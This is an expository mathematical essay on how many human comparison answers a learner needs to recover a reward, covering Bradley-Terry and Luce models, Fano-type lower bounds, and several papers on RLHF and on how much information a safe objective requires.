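A machine can ask a person which of two options is better instead of watching them act. Skalse and colleagues found that unlimited noisy answers to such questions reveal more about a reward than the other kinds of data they studied. But every answer takes someone's time, so it matters how many a learner needs.

The usual model of the answers goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It is a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, i and j:

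P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how chatbot developers use this model. People rank several responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward to the rankings and use it to train the chatbot.

### Rewards that sum to zero and weights that sum to one

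As with single picks, the answers don't reveal the additive constant. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, fix the constant by requiring the rewards to sum to zero. Luce's version of the model, from 1959, gives each option a positive weight instead:

wᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σ exp(βrₖ), so that P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

These weights sum to one, so they also lie on a unit simplex. This simplex differs from the one for rewards, as the three rooms show.

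| | First room | Second room | Third room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the simplex | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Same reward, with sum zero | 0.381 | −0.048 | −0.333 |
| Luce weights, β = 1 | 0.467 | 0.304 | 0.229 |
| Luce weights, β = 7 | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.006 |

Each room's Luce weight is the share of picks it would get if the person could choose among all three. These weights already include β, so they are enough to predict the person's answers, whereas predicting them from a reward on the simplex also requires knowing β.

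With β = 1, rewards on the simplex differ by at most 1, so one Luce weight can be at most e ≈ 2.72 times another. These rewards produce 46 per cent of the possible Luce weights by volume for two options, about 10 per cent for three, and less than a billionth for ten.

With β = 1 and rewards on the simplex, the person picks the better option at most 73.1 per cent of the time, so an answer carries at most 0.16 bits. With Luce weights, the person can choose much more reliably. If the weights are equally likely to be (0.99, 0.01) or (0.01, 0.99), an answer carries 0.92 bits, and this approaches 1 bit as the larger weight approaches 1.

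A prior that is uniform over rewards and one that is uniform over Luce weights are both "uniform on the simplex", but an answer is much more informative under the second. For two options and β = 1, an answer carries 0.056 bits on average under uniform rewards and 0.28 bits under uniform Luce weights. With ten options, an answer about a random pair carries only 0.0033 bits under uniform rewards, because the rewards are closer together. Under uniform Luce weights, it carries 0.28 bits regardless of the number of options.

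### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality turns a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Suppose the truth is one of M equally likely candidates and a learner has to guess which. At the start, the learner lacks log₂ M bits. After it has seen some data and made a guess, two kinds of uncertainty can remain. Whether the guess is wrong accounts for at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, finding the right candidate among the others takes less than log₂ M bits. So

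log₂ M − information ≤ 1 + P(error) × log₂ M

which we can rearrange as

P(error) ≥ 1 − (information + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 candidates and 5 bits of information, the learner guesses wrong at least 40 per cent of the time, whatever method it uses.

To apply this to a reward on the simplex, we need a set of candidates far enough apart that a good estimate singles one out. Suppose the learner must find every entry to within ε. We keep adding points to the set as long as each new one differs from all the others by more than 2ε in at least one of the first n − 1 entries. When no more points fit, boxes with sides of 4ε around the chosen points cover the whole simplex. The simplex has a volume of 1/(n − 1)! in these coordinates, so the number of points is at least

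M ≥ 1 / ((n − 1)! × (4ε)ⁿ⁻¹)

If each answer carries at most C bits and the learner may fail with probability δ, the number of answers N must satisfy

N ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ M − 1) / C

For ten options, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, there are at least 10.5 million candidates, or 23.3 bits. With C = 0.16, the learner needs at least 125 answers.

### Why 125 answers are far too few

The bound of 125 is correct but very loose, because it is calculated as if every answer carried the maximum possible information. Once the learner is choosing between rewards that differ by about 0.01, the person would answer nearly the same way under all of them, so each answer carries far less than 0.16 bits.

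A better choice of candidates takes this into account. Start at the centre of the simplex and divide the options into n/2 pairs. In each pair, raise one reward by slightly more than ε and lower the other by the same amount. This gives 2^(n/2) candidates. No two options differ by much more than 2ε under any of them, so by the ceiling β²w²/8 for a single choice, an answer carries at most about β²ε²/2 nats. Fano's inequality then gives

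N ≥ ln 2 × ((1 − δ)n − 2) / (β²ε²)

In the same example, the bound rises from 125 answers to about 48,500. Halving ε now quadruples the number of answers instead of adding a fixed number.

The number of comparisons can grow in proportion to log(1/ε) if the person never makes a mistake and the learner can design the questions. In Amin and Singh's lotteries, each answer halves the remaining range and so provides one bit. This stops working with a Boltzmann-rational person near the threshold, where the two options are almost equally good and the answer is close to a coin flip.

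### Learning only the affine class, or only what to choose

If the learner needs only the affine class, it can ignore the distance from the centre of the simplex. For ten options, it then has eight numbers to find instead of nine, which takes slightly fewer bits but may take more answers. When a reward is close to the centre, the gaps between its values are small, and the learner has to measure them accurately to find their proportions. In the three-room example, (0.467, 0.317, 0.217) and (0.714, 0.286, 0) are in the same affine class, but finding that class to a given precision takes about eight times as many answers for the first as for the second. Since rewards can be arbitrarily close to the centre, no fixed number of answers is enough for everyone.

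A learner that only has to choose well doesn't have this problem, because near the centre any choice is good enough. The hardest case for it is one option that is just over 2ε better than all the others, when it must find an option within 2ε of the best. If the learner asks about random pairs, only a share 2/n of its questions involve the good option, and the rest reveal nothing. An average question therefore carries about β²ε²/n nats, and we get

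N ≥ n × ((1 − δ) ln n − ln 2) / (β²ε²)

Someone who knows every reward to within ε can also pick an option within 2ε of the best, so this bound also applies to the harder task of learning every reward. The table compares the two tasks for ten options, ε = 0.01, β = 1, random pairs and a 90 per cent chance of success. The last column uses the usual large-sample formula for the best-fitting reward. It assumes the hardest case for picking an option, and a reward near the centre of the simplex for learning every reward.

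| What the learner must find | Size of the problem | Lower bound on answers | Answers by the large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward to within 0.01 | 23.3 bits | 138,000 | about 1.1 million |
| An option within 0.02 of the best | 3.3 bits | 138,000 | about 400,000 |

Asking only for a good choice reduces the number of bits needed by a factor of seven, but the number of answers by less than a factor of three. Each remaining bit takes more answers to learn because it concerns options that are nearly tied. Outside the hardest case, the reduction can be much larger.

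In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) describe the same trade-off using rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can describe something to a given accuracy. They point out that learning a near-optimal action never takes more bits than learning the optimal one. Suppose one of the three rooms is worth 1, the others are worth nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Finding the good room with certainty takes 1.585 bits, but a learner that may lose 0.1 on average needs only 1.02. Their learner chooses its own target action as it learns, and a single setting controls how much loss it accepts in exchange for needing fewer bits.

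In a model from *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024), each question reduces the machine's reward by 1, while each action earns between 0 and 1. The person's preferences are continuous, so identifying them exactly would take infinitely many bits. Each answer supplies only a finite number, so the machine must act before it knows the preferences fully.

Jeon and Van Roy prove that several simple strategies lose reward at a constant rate forever. A machine that asks at regular intervals keeps losing reward on questions. A machine that asks for a fixed period and then stops may settle permanently on the wrong action. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws one possible world from the machine's current belief and takes the best action for that world. It also fails, because asking is never the best action in a known world, so the machine never asks.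 Information-directed sampling weighs the expected loss of each action against the information that action would provide, and it brings the average loss per step down to zero.

### The range of rewards and the size of the error

Shah and colleagues studied the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee. They write the noise as σ, which corresponds to 1/β, and assume that every reward lies between −B and B. Their error measure gives more weight to pairs that the person compared more often. For n options and N answers, and leaving out numerical constants, the minimax squared error lies between

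(1/ζ) × σ²n/N and (ζ/γ) × σ²n/N

The maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the rewards that make the observed answers most probable, achieves the upper bound. Both bounds scale as n/N, but ζ and γ depend on the largest gap the model allows, 2B. In the Bradley–Terry model, if p is the probability of picking the better option at that gap, then γ = p(1 − p) and ζ = 1 / (4p(1 − p)).

| B/σ | p at the largest gap | Lower multiplier, 1/ζ | Upper multiplier, ζ/γ |
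|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.79 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 22.7 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.071 | 801 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.00018 | 121 million |

The first row matches two options on the simplex with β = 1, where the multipliers differ by a factor of eight. For a person who is right 98.2 per cent of the time, they differ by a factor of about 11,000. The bounds are therefore tight in n and N but very loose in the range. (The upper multiplier comes from the printed bound on the average error. The probability bound from which it is supposed to follow contains (ζ/γ)² instead, which would make the difference larger still.)

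The lower multiplier also shrinks as the range grows, even though allowing more rewards can't make the worst case easier. Shah and colleagues state that the true minimax error grows without limit if B can be arbitrarily large. In the last row of the table, the person makes only about one mistake in 22,000 answers, too few to show how large the gap is.

The choice of pairs to compare also matters. If no chain of comparisons links some options to the others, their relative rewards stay unknown. If a learner compares ten options only along a chain (first with second, second with third, and so on), the upper bound for ordinary squared error is 20 times larger than if it spread the same number of questions over all 45 pairs. For nearly equal rewards, the large-sample formula gives an error only 3.7 times larger, so the bound overstates how much the chain increases the error.

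Shah and colleagues also compared asking people which of two things is better with asking them for a numerical score. A score can carry many more bits than a comparison, but the error falls at the same rate in n and N for both. Which method works better depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and people's comparisons may well be less noisy than their scores.

### Responses that people rarely compared

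A chatbot can produce far too many responses for each to have its own reward. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with weights that sum to zero and have a limited total size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood error is at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / N)

The bound depends on the number of features, not the number of responses. As in Shah and colleagues' result, the error measure depends on which pairs people compared, and C depends on the allowed range. The evidence one answer gives about a gap g is proportional to 1 / (2 + exp(g) + exp(−g)). A proof that divides by the smallest value of this expression produces a constant that grows roughly like exp(G), where G is the largest gap allowed. The factor is about 9.5 for G = 2 and about 22,000 for G = 10.

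A later theorem by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) weakens this dependence. It covers Bradley–Terry answers when its other conditions hold, because each answer is a one-step demonstration with two possible actions. The limit on feature size appears only in a term of the squared error that falls as 1/N². Part of the improvement comes from their behaviour-weighted error measure.

A small average error doesn't guarantee a good choice. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which the response that looks best under the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. In the three-room example, suppose a person with reward (0.714, 0.286, 0) and β = 1 has compared the first two rooms a million times, but the third room with the first only once. The third room wins that comparison with probability 33 per cent. If it does, the best-fitting reward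 on the simplex is about (0.429, 0, 0.571), so the learner picks the worst room, and another million comparisons of the first two rooms wouldn't change that.

A pessimistic learner avoids this problem. It keeps all the rewards that fit the data reasonably well and chooses the option with the highest worst-case value under them. In the example, the first room is worth at least 0.429 under every such reward, while the third could be worth nothing, so the learner picks the first. Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner's loss falls as 1/√N if the data cover the good options well enough.

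They also examine full rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, the person picks their favourite using the Luce weights, then their favourite of the rest, and so on. The training of InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 separate comparisons. Four responses give six comparisons, which could carry 6 bits if they were independent, but the 24 possible rankings carry at most 4.6 bits. Splitting the ranking into pairs and fitting it as a whole both converge on the true reward, but fitting it as a whole gives a smaller error in large samples.

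### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must supply before a very capable agent can safely pursue a fixed objective. The designer has a true reward r\* over outcomes, with values between −1 and 1, and specifies a proxy reward r̂ before the agent learns how the world works. The agent then maximises r̂ with perfect knowledge of the world.

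Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. V₀ is the best average reward from a policy chosen without information about the world or the reward, such as leaving the agent untrained. V̄ is the average true reward when the agent skilfully maximises an objective unrelated to r\*, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward. They expect V̄ to be far below V₀, because an untrained robot falls over, whereas a capable one with an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

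The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to how good they are. If the agent's average reward reaches V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

In this bound, p is the highest probability, averaged over possible worlds, with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome. D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how different two probabilities are. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to give enough information about many of them. By the data processing inequality, a message of fixed length must contain at least as many bits as r̂ carries about r\*. If the designer communicates by answering comparisons, they need to give at least one answer per bit.

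Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with a world in which each outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and V† is 1/2. An argument specific to this world gives a lower bound of 3.98 million bits, and the general theorem gives 1.96 million. The designer could reach V† by sending a list of about 693,000 safe outcomes, because there is then an even chance that at least one of them is attainable. The list takes about 7.9 million bits, which is about four times the general bound.

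The bound depends on how we write the reward. If we replace the rewards 0 and 1 with 1/2 and 1, no preference changes and r̂ carries the same information. But V† becomes 3/4, V̄ becomes about 1/2, and the general bound falls from 1.96 million bits to 177,000. Both are valid lower bounds, so we can use the larger one. The smaller one would make the task seem easier than it is.

The number of bits needed depends mostly on the assumption that rewards are independent, which means that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single detail. In Zhu and colleagues' model, learning about one outcome does give information about others. If the reward is a weighted sum of 20 known features and 10 bits per weight are precise enough, 200 bits specify the reward for every outcome.

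Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups with the same reward. The bound has the same form, but p now refers to reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so p may stay very small. That is plausible for some groups, but if the agent could always reach every group, p would be 1 and the bound in the example would fall to about 2 bits. Neither theorem establishes how well preferences generalise, which is an empirical question.

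Their example of a coding agent suggests that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, but the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are. With V† = 1/2, the formula requires a terabyte per outcome only if V̄ + σ̄/2 is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

The result also depends on fixing the objective in advance. Suppose the agent in the simple world first learned which outcomes were attainable, then asked about them one at a time until the designer called one safe. This would take about 1,000 questions on average, but the answers would carry only 11.4 bits in total because nearly all would be "no". Marklund and colleagues recommend learning preferences during deployment for a similar reason. They also prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy reward does better than V₀ if the agent optimises it only weakly, but they don't show that the improvement is large.

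### The person as a channel of limited capacity

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) places the limit in the person instead of the objective. What the person wants (U) shapes their judgement (H), which shapes their feedback (Y), and each stage passes on limited information. By the data processing inequality, the feedback carries no more information about U than the stage with the lower limit allows. Cao calls this lower limit the total capacity, C. If a person can only answer yes or no, C is at most 1 bit, however carefully they think.

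The lower bound applies Fano's inequality to M equally likely targets. Each target has its own suitable action, and any action that suits a different target loses at least L. The average loss is then at least

L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

or zero, if this is negative. With 1,024 targets, C = 0.16 and L = 1, the machine loses at least 0.88 on average. To get the loss down to 0.1, it would need a capacity of at least 8 bits. With only two targets, the bound is zero for every C and so gives no information.

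Cao concludes that adding more labels can't overcome this limit, because the size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula. That follows only if each target gets a single piece of feedback, as in the model. N answers that reflect the same preference can carry up to N × C bits. In the example, the bound drops to zero after 57 answers. A fixed limit is reasonable for a machine that hears from each person once, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that keeps learning about one person.

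The upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained system does on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for m training examples, the difference is at most

√((KL + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

KL measures how far training moved the system from its starting point. Cao proves that its average is at most mC plus some other terms, where m is the number of examples and C is the person's capacity. The allowance is found by dividing this bound by 2m and taking the square root, so m cancels from the main term and the allowance never falls below √(C/2), with C converted to nats. This minimum is 0.24 for C = 0.16 bits. At 2.9 bits it reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so the guarantee rules nothing out. In a real system KL may be much smaller than mC, so the system could still generalise well, but knowing the person's capacity wouldn't be enough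 to show it.

Cao adds that the two bounds refer to the same loss only if the training data come from the artificial set of M targets and the machine is scored in a particular way. The capacity is also hard to measure because it depends on both the person and which targets are likely.
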